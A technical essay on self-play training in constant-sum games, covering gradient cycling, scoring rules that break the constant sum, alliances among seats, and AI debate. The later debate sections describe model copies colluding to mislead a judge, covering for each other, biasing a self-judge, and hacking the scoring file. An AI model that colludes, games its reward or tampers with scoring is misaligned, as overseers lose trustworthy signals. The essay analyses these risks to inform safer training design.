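The first component of g increases by 4 for each unit of y, and the second decreases by 4 for each unit of x. If g were the gradient of a function, these two rates would be equal, so no such function exists.

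At x = y = 0.7 the update is (0.8, −0.8). Seat 1 shows more heads to match seat 2, while seat 2 shows fewer to avoid a match. Once y falls below 0.5, seat 1 begins to show more tails, and when x also falls below 0.5, seat 2 begins to show more heads again. With very small steps, the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5) without getting any closer. Letcher and colleagues compare this motion to a physical system that conserves energy, where the squared distance from the equilibrium corresponds to the energy.

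Because real training takes finite steps, the distance from the equilibrium grows, by about 2% per step with a step size of 0.05. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) reports such divergence in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors when each player followed its own policy gradient. It attributes the divergence to updates that assume the opponent will stay the same, and proposes an update that also accounts for how the opponent is about to change. This method converged in both games, but it can't create a joint objective in a constant-sum game, because the joint return is c for any parameters.

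In shared-parameter self-play on a constant-sum game, the own-seat update g = ∂aV1 − ∂bV1 is a gradient exactly when M, the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂a∂bV1, is symmetric at every θ. This is because differentiating g with respect to θ gives a symmetric matrix plus M − Mᵀ. M measures how the benefit of changing seat 1's play depends on seat 2's play. In labelled matching pennies, M is not symmetric, because the entry linking seat 1's use of x to seat 2's use of y is 4, while the entry linking seat 1's use of y to seat 2's use of x is 0.

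M is zero when the benefit of a change doesn't depend on the opponent at all. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call such games transitive. In a transitive game, every set of parameters has a rating f, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings:

V1(a,b) = f(a) − f(b)

The own-seat update is then 2∇f(θ), so training performs gradient ascent on f, which measures skill. Suppose two copies of a model each answer the same ten questions, and each copy's return is its own number of correct answers minus the other's. Training might raise f, the expected number of correct answers, from 6 to 8, but both copies would still have an expected return of 0 because each copy's correct answers count against the other.

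Chess players' results roughly fit the Elo model, in which the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the best direction for learning is again along ∇f, whoever the opponent is, but that the gradient nearly vanishes against a much weaker opponent. In the Elo model, a player who wins 99% of games gets a gradient about 25 times smaller than one who wins half. The gradient is largest against an opponent of equal strength, which self-play always provides.

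Few games are purely transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between parametrised players is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one, in which each player's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. The cyclic component can make training cycle even without seat labels. Hennes and colleagues show that policy gradients circle the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. In a version with unequal payoffs, even the network's average strategy over time did not converge to the equilibrium.

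According to Murphy's overview, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess, but can oscillate in games with hidden information, such as poker.

A self-play program can have a clear objective at each step but no single objective for the whole of training. Liu and colleagues write their update as ∇J(θ), but in general no single function J has that gradient. Li and colleagues' objective, the expected return against a frozen copy, is a function of the learner's parameters, but it changes whenever the copy does. Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as an algorithm that "poses and masters a sequence of objectives". Each objective is to beat the current copy, and in a constant-sum game none rewards a gain that both copies could share.

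Splitting the own-seat update into half the joint gradient and a competitive part differs from splitting the Jacobian into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* uses the Jacobian split to distinguish games in which players climb a common function from games in which they rotate. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) cautions that a game's update can't in general be split into the updates of one game of each kind. Dividing the returns into S and D always works, but the competitive part doesn't have to rotate, as in the quiz, where it is the whole update and climbs f.

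### How a trained network treats its copy

Constant-sum rewards never favour two copies that help each other, but a network trained on them might still help a copy of itself. The own-seat update discourages help that changes the game's result, because that help lowers the helper's return. It gives no signal about choices that leave the result unchanged, such as which move to make when every move loses.

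A constant-sum reward also gives no direct signal about situations that the game never contains. Two networks could both play perfect tic-tac-toe, yet one might always confess when it meets a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, while the other never does. Tic-tac-toe would have given both networks the same rewards. The network that a training run produced would depend on what it had learned before self-play and how it generalised from the game. A language model, for example, has already been trained on a lot of text about cooperation and betrayal before it plays its first game.

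## What "exactly constant" requires

Small details of a game's scoring can stop the returns from adding up to a constant. A bonus for draws, a penalty for illegal moves or a discount on late rewards can each give the two copies something to gain together, even in a game that most people would call zero-sum.

### The precise condition

The joint gradient is zero if the two returns add up to c in every game the network could play. A network with a softmax output gives every move a nonzero probability, so the condition normally covers every game the program allows, including games full of terrible moves.

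It is also enough for the sum to average c for every θ, even if it differs between games, because the joint return is that average and the gradient of a constant is zero. Suppose the program rolls a die after each game of tic-tac-toe and adds the result to both returns. The sum then ranges from 2 to 12, but it averages 7 for every θ because the players can't influence the die. The extra points make the updates noisier but don't change their average.

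The sum of the rewards must stay constant as θ changes, not just at the current θ. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each copy confesses with probability 0.999. Both confess in 99.8% of games, so the sum would probably be −14 in every game of a 100-game sample. The joint gradient is still −10, because the sum would change if the copies confessed less often. Anyone checking a game therefore has to try moves that the trained network rarely makes, as Li and colleagues do with random and illegal moves.

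The constant may depend on the starting position if the policy doesn't choose that position. For example, suppose two players divide a pot, and a coin toss decides whether it holds 10 or 20 coins. The average sum is 15 however they play. If the policy could pick the pot, it would have a joint objective, which is to pick 20. A program can also mix games that have different constants, as long as the policy doesn't decide which game comes next.

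The condition applies to the rewards used in training, which may not reflect the players' situation within the game. In the negotiation game that Liu and colleagues use, the two players value resources differently, so a trade can leave both better off. But the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, so their rewards always sum to zero. If each player's reward were instead the increase in the value of its own resources, the joint return would rise with every trade that helped both.

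### Games that train like constant-sum games

A varying sum doesn't always change what the network learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, prisoner 1's expected return is V1 = −2 + p − 6q, where p and q are the two prisoners' probabilities of confessing. The term −6q depends only on the other prisoner, so it disappears when the program differentiates V1 through prisoner 1's own moves. Replacing the −6 with another number, for both prisoners, changes the joint return but not the own-seat update:

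| Effect of the other prisoner's confession | Joint return | Joint gradient | Own-seat update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 (the original game) | −4 − 10p | −10 | 2 |
| −1 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| +1 | −4 + 4p | 4 | 2 |

The game is constant-sum with −1, and both prisoners always receive the same return with +1. The network learns to confess in all three games. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) calls a game like the original "zero-sum equivalent" and payoff terms like −6q "nonstrategic". It also identifies games that, like this one, are equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game.

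*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) notes that any game splits into a zero-sum game and one with identical payoffs, which is the split into S and D. The paper favors a different split, which sets the nonstrategic part aside. The prisoner's dilemma is a good argument for doing so, because its joint gradient is −10 but its training is exactly the same as with a joint gradient of zero.

A game can be equivalent to a zero-sum game even if it has a large cooperative component. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) blends a cooperative and a competitive game, and in its example the blend stays zero-sum equivalent until the cooperative game has five sixths of the weight.

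A constant sum therefore rules out a joint objective, while a varying sum allows one but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue it. The network can do so when a seat's own moves affect the sum, as they do in the scoring rules below.

### Draws

Li and colleagues pay both seats 0 for a draw, which keeps the sum at 0. Suppose a designer pays each player 0.1 instead, perhaps to discourage reckless play. In rock-paper-scissors, two copies that choose the three actions with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ draw with probability x₁² + x₂² + x₃², so the joint return is

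0.2 × (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)

This is lowest, at about 0.067, when the three actions are equally likely. It is highest, at 0.2, when both copies always play the same action. The copies can therefore gain together by becoming predictable.

For the network from the previous section, which plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the bonus changes the update as follows:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
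|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive part | −0.1000 | 0.1800 | −0.0800 |
| Half the joint gradient | 0.0120 | −0.0048 | −0.0072 |
| Own-seat update | −0.0880 | 0.1752 | −0.0872 |

The bonus favours rock because rock is the most common action and so the easiest to match. But the competitive part is much larger, so rock still becomes less likely. The copies also could not settle on always playing rock, since a player who switched to paper would earn 1 instead of 0.1. The draw bonus would have to exceed 1 to make switching worse than staying with rock.

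Football league scoring is not constant-sum. A win earns 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, so the two scores add up to 3 after a decisive game but only 2 after a draw. If tic-tac-toe were scored this way, random players, who draw about 13% of their games, would have an average joint return of about 2.87. Perfect players always draw, so their joint return would be 2.

League scoring also rewards shared risks. A gamble that gives each player an even chance of winning is worth 1.5 points to each, compared with 1 for a draw. In chess, scored 1, ½ and 0, the gamble and the draw are worth the same.

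The two examples are easier to compare on one scale. Subtracting 1.5 from each league score and dividing by 1.5 turns a win into +1, a loss into −1 and a draw into −⅓. League scoring therefore penalises each player by ⅓ for a draw. In rock-paper-scissors, this penalty would favour an even mix of the three actions, because that mix makes draws least likely.

### Forfeits and time-outs

A rule that penalizes one player without rewarding the other also breaks the constant sum. PettingZoo's *Classic*, the documentation for board and card games in a software library, describes such a rule. Most of these games give a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An illegal move ends the game, and the player who made it receives the same reward as for a loss while the others receive 0. With two players, the rewards therefore sum to 0 after a normal win and −1 after an illegal move.

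The joint return is then minus the probability that a game ends with an illegal move. This rewards the two copies together for avoiding illegal moves, which the designer wants anyway, but the rule also affects how they treat each other. A player who is about to win gets 0 instead of 1 if its opponent makes an illegal move, so it gains by keeping the position simple enough for the opponent to play legally. A player who is certain to lose gets −1 either way, so it can make an illegal move to deny its opponent the win without lowering its own reward.

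Giving the other player +1 would restore the zero sum, but it would also reward players for confusing their opponents into illegal moves. Another solution is to have the program choose only from the list of legal moves that PettingZoo supplies with each observation, so that it never triggers the penalty.

Language models write their moves as text, so they can easily produce an invalid one. Before training, games played by Liu and colleagues' model lasted 1.69 moves on average. A complete game of tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many of these games probably ended with an invalid move. Under PettingZoo's rule, the joint return would then have started well below zero, leaving plenty of room for a shared gain.

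Time limits can cause the same problem. Suppose a program stops long games and gives both players 0. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the sum drops from 1 to 0, so the two copies together gain by finishing in time. Giving each player ½ instead would fix this. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the sum is 0 whether or not the game finishes, so it stays constant.

### Discounting and game length

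Many reinforcement learning programs multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every move before the reward arrives. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the winner of a game of T moves gets γ^T and the loser gets nothing, so their rewards sum to γ^T. With γ = 0.99, the sum is 0.82 after 20 moves and 0.55 after 60. Two evenly matched copies would average 0.41 each in 20-move games and 0.27 each in 60-move games, so both benefit from ending games quickly.

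With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the returns are γ^T and −γ^T, which always sum to zero. The winner gains from a quick win, and the loser gains just as much from holding out. If a loss counts as 0 instead, the loser's return is 0 however long the game lasts, so it has no reason to hold out.

Discounting therefore breaks the equivalence between the two usual scorings of chess. Aghajohari and colleagues include discounting in their proof for zero-sum games. If the two players' rewards add up to zero at every step, multiplying both by the same discount leaves the total at zero. Zero is the only constant total that discounting preserves when games vary in length.

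The program must also discount both players' returns by the same number of moves. Suppose seat 1 wins at tic-tac-toe on the seventh move, after making four moves to seat 2's three. If the program discounts each seat's return by that seat's own moves, the returns are 0.99⁴ and −0.99³, which add up to about −0.01 instead of 0. Liu and colleagues avoid these problems by setting the discount factor to 1.

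Rewards for individual moves can have the same effect. A designer who wants shorter games might subtract 0.01 from a player's reward for each move it makes. The sum is then −0.2 after 20 moves and −0.6 after 60, so both copies gain from shorter games. In a game with a fixed number of moves, the same penalty would leave the sum constant.

Game length can change a great deal during training. In Liu and colleagues' run, the average rose from 1.69 to 9.55 moves. A penalty of 0.01 per move would therefore have lowered the joint return from about −0.02 to −0.10.

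Intermediate rewards can also let both copies gain at once. Suppose a chess program receives 1 point for capturing a pawn and its opponent loses nothing. Two copies that exchange pawns each gain a point, so both benefit from a series of even exchanges. Deducting a point from the opponent for every captured pawn removes the shared gain.

### Unequal weights on the two seats

Even when the returns add up to a constant, the program can introduce a joint term by weighting one seat more than the other. Standard training weights them equally. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) proves that the usual shared-policy update is equivalent on average to picking one player at random and improving that player's own reward while the others keep the current policy.

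Suppose instead that the program multiplies seat 1's return by w1 and seat 2's by w2. In a constant-sum game ∂bV2 = −∂bV1, so the update becomes

w1 ∂aV1 − w2 ∂bV1 = ½(w1 + w2)g + ½(w1 − w2)∇V1(θ,θ)

The term ½(w1 + w2)g is the ordinary own-seat update with a different step size. The joint term ½(w1 − w2)∇V1(θ,θ) changes both copies' moves to raise the return of the seat with the larger weight. It appears because the weighted returns sum to w2c + (w1 − w2)R1, which varies with R1 unless the weights are equal.

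In matching pennies without seat labels, a network that shows heads with probability 0.7 has own-seat terms of +0.8 and −0.8, which cancel. If seat 2 gets half the weight of seat 1, the terms become +0.8 and −0.4. The network then learns to show heads more and more often until seat 1 wins every game, even though the rewards are still zero-sum.

A seat label can prevent this. If the network has separate parameters for each seat, the weights affect only how fast each seat learns, and neither learns to lose. In a large network, most parameters probably influence both seats, so a label may not remove the problem completely.

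A program can also weight the two seats unequally if it normalises their returns separately, dividing each seat's returns by their own standard deviation. The weights are still equal if both standard deviations come from the same games, because R2 = c − R1 has the same spread as R1. For example, if seat 1 wins 90 of 100 games scored +1 and −1, the standard deviation is 0.6 for both seats.

But suppose the program still uses a standard deviation of 1 for seat 2, left over from when the games were even. The weights are then about 1.67 and 1, and the joint term is 0.33∇V1(θ,θ), which favours the seat that is already winning. Separate baselines don't have this effect, because subtracting a number from a return doesn't change the return's weight.

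Separate normalisation would also undo the exact cancellation that Nie and colleagues found when a program scores one text in both roles. With weights of 1.67 and 1, the gradient would be 0.67∇V1(θ,θ) instead of zero. The model would learn to write a strong strategy for one player and a weak one for the other.

Averaging over moves also makes the weights unequal. In the seven-move game of tic-tac-toe, dividing each seat's update by its number of moves gives seat 1 a weight of ¼ and seat 2 a weight of ⅓. Liu and colleagues don't divide by response length, but their reason is to avoid favouring responses of a particular length.

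The joint term is zero in a symmetric game where both copies respond in the same way to mirror-image positions, because V1(θ,θ) is then constant. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, unequal weights change only the step size.

In asymmetric games, V1(θ,θ), the quantity a joint term would act on, can change considerably. During Liu and colleagues' training, the share of self-play games won by the first player rose from 42.7% to 62.4%. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, that player's average return rose from about −0.15 to +0.25, while the second player's fell by the same amount. The training update weights the two players equally, so this change doesn't require a joint term.

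### Clipping

PPO and GRPO limit how far a move's probability can change while the program reuses one batch of games. With the common limit of 20%, a move stops receiving updates once its probability has risen by 20% if its weight is positive, or fallen by 20% if its weight is negative. Liu and colleagues use this limit and go through each batch twice.

Clipping can affect the two seats differently even when their returns are exact opposites. If a winning move starts at 5% probability, the program stops raising it at 6%. A winning move that starts at 90% never reaches the limit, which would be 108%. If the network makes confident moves in seat 1 and uncertain ones in seat 2, clipping may limit the updates from seat 2's wins more than those from seat 1's, which works like a lower weight on part of seat 2's update.

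Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because the probabilities haven't changed yet. The imbalance therefore depends on how much the program reuses each batch and how large its steps are.

### How much a near miss matters

If the sum of the returns is always within ε of c, then the joint return is between c − ε and c + ε for every θ. Training can therefore raise it by at most 2ε.

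The joint gradient has a similar bound. Because the expected score is zero, subtracting c from the sum of the returns doesn't change the gradient:

∇[V1(θ,θ) + V2(θ,θ)] = E[ (R1(τ) + R2(τ) − c) · ∇ log P_θ(τ) ]

The factor in brackets is at most ε in absolute value, so the length of the joint gradient is at most ε times the average length of the score.

With a draw bonus of 0.1 in rock-paper-scissors, the rewards sum to either 0 or 0.2, both within ε = 0.1 of c = 0.1. At probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average length of the score is about 1.03, so the joint gradient has length at most 0.103. Its actual length is about 0.030.

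The bound on the gradient is weaker in long games, because every move adds to the score. If the moves contribute similar amounts, the typical length of the score grows with the square root of their number, so a game with 100 times as many moves has a bound about 10 times as large. The limit of 2ε on the joint return does not depend on the game's length.

When violations are large but rare, their probability matters more than ε. An illegal move under PettingZoo's rule shifts the sum by 1, but if illegal moves end at most 1% of games, the joint return is within 0.01 of zero. This bound holds only while illegal moves stay that rare, so a low rate at the end of training is weak evidence that the bound held at the beginning.

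A small ε can have a large effect on behaviour, because where the competitive part of the own-seat update is close to zero, a tiny joint gradient can determine the direction of training. Nie and colleagues give a related example about equilibria. If a designer multiplies the payoffs in matching pennies by any positive number, however small, the only equilibrium is for both players to mix heads and tails evenly, but if the number is zero, every strategy is an equilibrium.

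This can happen when a network trains on rock-paper-scissors. With very small steps near the even mix, the competitive part of the gradient moves the network in a circle, so only the joint term's gradient changes the radius. A draw bonus of 0.1 increases the radius by about 44% per lap, and a bonus of 0.01 increases it by about 4%. League scoring, which penalizes draws, shrinks it by about 70% per lap. The sign of the joint term therefore determines whether the network approaches the equilibrium, and its size affects only how quickly.

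The competitive part can also vanish because the players' choices no longer affect the result. Suppose two strong chess programs would draw from a position however they continue. If each move subtracts 0.001 from the player's reward, both gain by repeating moves to end the game sooner, and reducing this shared penalty is the only thing left to learn.

Normalisation can make such a small reward as influential as a large one. GRPO gives returns of 0.001, 0.001, 0 and 0 the same weights as returns of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The AdamW optimiser, which Liu and colleagues use, can have a similar effect. It divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent updates, so a small but consistent gradient can still produce large steps.

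But while the results of games still vary, they can hide a small reward. If the returns are +1 and −1, the noise in their average is about 1/√n after n games, so it takes roughly a million games to fall to 0.001. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, which is enough to detect a reward that small. Liu and colleagues trained for 400 steps with 128 samples each, about 51,000 in total, so a reward of 0.001 would probably have had little effect except where the result was already settled.

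## More than two seats, and rewards that change

The proof that the joint gradient is zero works for any number of seats. If the returns of n seats always add up to c, the joint return V1 + V2 + … + Vn equals c for every θ. Two copies therefore have nothing to gain together in a two-seat game. With three seats, R1 + R2 = c − R3, so seats 1 and 2 can both do better if seat 3 does worse. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, point out that an alliance of some of the players can improve its members' results even though the whole group can't.

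### Two seats against a third

Suppose seats 1 and 2 always receive the same return u, and seat 3 receives −2u. The total is always zero. Write ∂₁, ∂₂ and ∂₃ for the derivatives through the moves of seats 1, 2 and 3 alone. The own-seat update is then

g = ∂₁V1 + ∂₂V2 + ∂₃V3 = (∂₁u + ∂₂u) − 2∂₃u

The part in brackets is the gradient of u through the moves of seats 1 and 2, which is the update they would get if they shared the payoff u. The last term trains seat 3 to lower u.

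For example, let seats 1 and 2 each show heads or tails. If the coins match, seat 3 pays each of them a point, and if they differ, each pays seat 3 a point. Seat 3 makes no choice. If a network without seat labels shows heads with probability x, seats 1 and 2 each have an expected return of u = (2x − 1)², which is 0.16 at x = 0.7. In matching pennies, the two own-seat terms at x = 0.7 were +0.8 and −0.8, which cancelled. Here both are +0.8, so the network learns to show heads every time. Each of their returns rises from 0.16 to 1, while seat 3's falls from −0.32 to −2.

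Assigning the seats at random doesn't change this. Each copy's return, averaged over the three seats, is zero for every x, but the update still trains whichever copies sit in seats 1 and 2 to coordinate.

Adding a seat can give any game a constant total. *On zero-sum game formulation of non zero-sum game* (2018) adds a player who receives minus the sum of the other players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, this player would gain a point for every year that either prisoner serves. The total is then always zero, but the two prisoners can gain as much as before by staying silent together. A constant total over three or more seats therefore doesn't limit what two of them can gain together.

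The payoffs u, u and −2u also occur in Dou Dizhu, a popular card game. Zhang and colleagues describe how one player becomes the landlord and competes against two peasants, who cooperate. In a scoring example from *AlphaDou* (2024), the landlord stands to win or lose 24 points and each peasant 12.

*DouZero* (2021) describes agents that learned this game by self-play and compares them with an earlier program, DeltaDou. Against DeltaDou's landlord, DeltaDou's peasants won 58.8% of games and DouZero's peasants won 68.4%, a gain of 9.6 points. Against DeltaDou's peasants, DeltaDou's landlord won 41.2% of games and DouZero's landlord won 48.7%, a gain of 7.5 points. The paper suggests that its peasants may have gained more because they learned to cooperate. The two-point difference between the gains is weak evidence for this, since the landlord's role may leave less room for improvement.

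### Alliances that training misses

Two seats can also share a gain when their returns differ. The split of the own-seat update into a joint and a competitive part works for any pair of seats:

∂₁V1 + ∂₂V2 = ½(∂₁ + ∂₂)(V1 + V2) + ½(∂₁ − ∂₂)(V1 − V2)

When the three seats' returns sum to a constant c, V1 + V2 = c − V3, so the first term equals −½(∂₁ + ∂₂)V3. This term trains seats 1 and 2 to jointly lower seat 3's return.

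The competitive term can outweigh the joint one, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Hughes and colleagues show this with a three-player game called Odd One Out. Each player picks one of two actions, and a player whose action differs from both of the others wins 1. If all three pick the same action, each gets ⅓. Suppose the third player always picks the same action. If the other two both pick the other action, the third player wins. The other two would do best by each matching the third player three quarters of the time, earning ⅜ each. When Hughes and colleagues simulated learning by policy gradient, both players moved towards never matching, and so towards earning nothing.

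The split into joint and competitive terms explains why. If both players match the third with probability ½, the joint term pushes that probability up with a slope of ⅓, but the competitive term pushes it down with a slope of 1. Matching lowers a player's own reward, and most of the benefit goes to the other matching player. Hughes and colleagues sampled 1,000 symmetric three-player games and found a dilemma of this general kind in 54% of them.

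The same failure appeared in a longer game, Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and on each turn gives one away or throws one out. The player with the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. Two players who swapped chips could get ½ each, but three learning agents all learned to throw their chips away and got ⅓ each. When a program that copied one learner's moves replaced another player, that learner began to give chips, because the program gave chips back. When agents could sign binding contracts, pairs formed alliances against the third.

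These agents learned separately, but sharing parameters alone probably wouldn't create the alliance. The own-seat update counts a returned gift only if the current policy already tends to return gifts within the same game. It doesn't account for a change to θ making the other copy more generous too.

### Teams

Fixed teams remove the conflict between allies. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) defines a two-team zero-sum game as one where one team's payoff is U and the other's is −U. If every player receives its team's payoff, the own-seat terms for the team with payoff U add up to the gradient of U through all its members' moves. Teammates then have a joint objective, although the two teams together have none. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, also has copies of one network on both sides.

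If the teams differ in size, giving every player its team's payoff makes the total over all seats vary. Dou Dizhu avoids this by doubling the landlord's stake. The doubling has little to do with whether the peasants cooperate, since they share an objective either way.

Team-mates can also gain by coordinating in ways their opponent can't see. Suppose two team-mates each show heads or tails, and win if their coins match each other and differ from the opponent's. If they choose independently, an opponent who knows their probabilities can hold them to one win in four. If they could both see a coin toss hidden from the opponent and copy it, they would win half their games. Training would therefore reward two copies for finding a private signal. The minimax theorem guarantees that a player in a two-player zero-sum game loses nothing by revealing its mixed strategy in advance. It fails for teams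 because independent team-mates can't match what a coordinated team achieves.

### Debate as a constant-sum game

The rules of chess fix how a finished game is scored, but in many language-model systems a judge, which can itself be a model, assigns the score. One example is AI debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way for people to supervise systems on questions too hard for people to answer directly. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. The same network can play both debaters, which keeps them equally strong.

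Irving and colleagues made the game zero-sum, with each debater maximising its probability of winning. They also suggested a graded version, in which the judge gives Alice a score *a* between −1 and 1 and Bob receives −*a*. Similarly, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one player's reward is the probability that the judge accepts a claim, and the other player's is 1 minus that probability.

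Irving and colleagues decided against rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because the judge has no independent test of honesty and the two could collude on lies that agree with each other. Such a reward would give the copies a joint objective, which they could pursue by misleading the judge.

They also considered using a new pair of agents for each round, with the judge scoring each pair separately. The Alice of round 7 would then have no reason to defend a mistake by the Alice of round 2. If every Alice received the same score instead, they would become a team and would again be rewarded for covering for each other.

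Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on the judge's confidence p that their side was right, and compared this with two other rewards:

| Reward for each debater | Sum if the judge is undecided | Sum if the judge is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, p | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | 0 | 0 |
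| Logarithm, log p | −1.39 | −2.41 |

With the logarithm, two copies get a higher combined reward if the judge stays undecided. Each still gains by raising the judge's confidence in its own side, but the incentive is much stronger for the debater who is behind. In head-to-head debates against the model trained on plain confidence, the log-odds model won 42% and the logarithm model won 41%. The varying sum made little difference to skill, although we can't tell from win rates alone whether the debaters argued less forcefully against each other.

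In some forms of debate, the players' rewards have no fixed total. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover, which breaks a claim into smaller ones, against an estimator, which gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The estimator's penalty is its squared error, while the prover earns rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. A good estimator receives no penalty on an obviously true claim, but it receives a penalty of 0.25 on a claim it rates at 50%. Both can therefore do well if the prover reaches the right answer through easy claims. Guan and Hou kept separate weights for the two roles and found that training didn't produce reliable reasoning. They attribute this to a mismatch between the game's equilibria and what gradient training can learn. Their experiment didn't isolate the effect of the varying total.

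### When the network is also the judge

If θ influences the scoring, the joint gradient gets a second term:

∇[V1(θ,θ) + V2(θ,θ)] = E[ (R1 + R2) · ∇ log P_θ(τ) ] + E[ ∇R1 + ∇R2 ]

The first term covers which games occur, and the second covers how a given game's score changes with θ. If the returns add up to c for every θ, the first term is zero by the earlier proof, and the second is zero because it is the derivative of a constant.

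One network can play both debaters and the judge without creating a joint objective for the debaters, as long as the judge divides a fixed total between them. If the total is 1 and Alice gets 0.6, Bob gets 0.4. Training may change how the network judges, and may even make it favour one side, but it can't give both debaters more. If the judge instead marks each debater separately out of 10, marks of 7 and 6 can become 9 and 9 without any improvement in the debate.

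Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, use separate marks. One language model writes questions as the proposer, answers them as the solver and marks both as the judge. With all marks on a scale from 0 to 1, let Q be the mark for a question and S the average mark for its answers. If the output is in the right format, the rewards are

proposer: ⅓Q + ⅓(1 − S) + ⅓
solver: ½S + ½

These add up to 7/6 + ⅓Q + S/6, which ranges from about 1.17 to 1.67. The proposer and solver compete over S, but the proposer can raise Q without lowering the solver's reward. Chen and colleagues intended this, and note that with a judge, self-play no longer has to be zero-sum. A 3-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 4.54% across their benchmarks.

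In this system, better questions and answers raise the total reward, but so would a more lenient judge. Training doesn't reward leniency directly, because the judge's reward depends only on whether its output has the right format. But the judge shares its parameters with the other two roles, so their updates can change how it grades as a side effect.

Fixing the total reward wouldn't make a self-judging network accurate. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) distinguishes self-correction from self-confirmation, in which a model reinforces its own preferences. A judge that always favoured the more confident debater would reinforce that bias while still awarding exactly 1 point per debate.

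### When the judge is retrained

Developers often retrain a judge during self-play because the players outgrow it. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a challenger to write tasks that a solver does badly on. The judge stays frozen while both train, then learns from pairs of their latest answers. Each pair has a presumed ranking. For example, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's because only the solver has trained to answer well. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods got worse after two.

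If the judge's average mark for the solver's answers is r, the challenger's basic reward is 1 − r. These rewards add up to 1 under any judge, so retraining the judge changes only how the total is split. Chu and colleagues call the game "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum" because the challenger's reward also includes a penalty for repetitive or malformed tasks.

If the program reads a separate score for each player, the total can change from one version of the judge to the next. Suppose the first version always awards a total of 1 point, and the second, after training on transcripts of polite debates, always awards 1.2. The joint gradient is zero at each update because the current judge awards the same total in every game. Yet the copies' politeness in earlier games has raised the total in later games by 0.2 points.

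The gradient for a single game doesn't include this effect, because each move gets credit only for the return of its own game, which ends before anyone retrains the judge. To train the network to influence future judges, a program would have to either differentiate through the retraining, as LOLA differentiates through an opponent's next update, or add rewards from later games to the return. A developer could also select for this influence by accident. If several training runs produce different judges and the developer keeps the run with the highest total reward, that run may be one whose players made the judge give higher rewards.

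Fixing the total in the training code prevents the drift. Over 1,000 games worth 1 point each, two copies share 1,000 points no matter how the judge changes. In a related argument, Irving and colleagues say that a debater that remembers earlier debates has nothing to gain by treating debates as parts of a longer game, because each one is zero-sum.

### When play can change the score

A capable player might also interfere with the scoring directly. Irving and colleagues warn that Alice could hack the debate's software so that the game stops being zero-sum and "both Alice and Bob win forever".

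Whether tampering can raise the debaters' total reward depends on how the training code computes the second return. Suppose a debater gains control of the file that stores the judge's scores. If the code reads a score for each debater, writing 1 for both raises the total from 1 to 2. If it reads only Alice's score, R1, and computes Bob's as 1 − R1, the total is 1 whatever the file contains. For example, an entry of 1,000 for Alice would give Bob −999.

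The subtraction also preserves Bob's reason to object to Alice's hack, because it makes her false win a loss for him. Irving and colleagues hope that Bob would expose the hack, since pointing it out could win him the debate. Without the subtraction, if the hack gives both players a win, Bob gains nothing by reporting it.

This doesn't remove the incentive to hack, because each copy still gains by changing the score in its own favour. It also works only while the players can't interfere with the subtraction. If a player can crash the program and the code then gives both players 0, the total is no longer constant.

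### A trained debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges by voting eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets 1 − r, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and him 0.25. Kenton and colleagues describe the game as constant-sum rather than strictly zero-sum, and note that the difference doesn't affect its equilibria.

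The program holds the other player fixed by choosing one turn of the debate at random, sampling several versions of it and updating the network only on those. In a longer version of the debate, Alice also replies to Bob's criticism, and the program picks each of the three turns equally often. This gives the two players' returns equal weight. Choosing the speaker first and then the turn would give Bob's return twice the weight of Alice's.

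One experiment directly tested whether one copy goes easy on another. In one version, Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real errors. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. In another version, the instructions told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice, and he behaved the same way by the end. A concession raises Alice's reward and lowers Bob's, so training on the constant-sum reward removed concessions, along with some of the honesty the instructions asked for.

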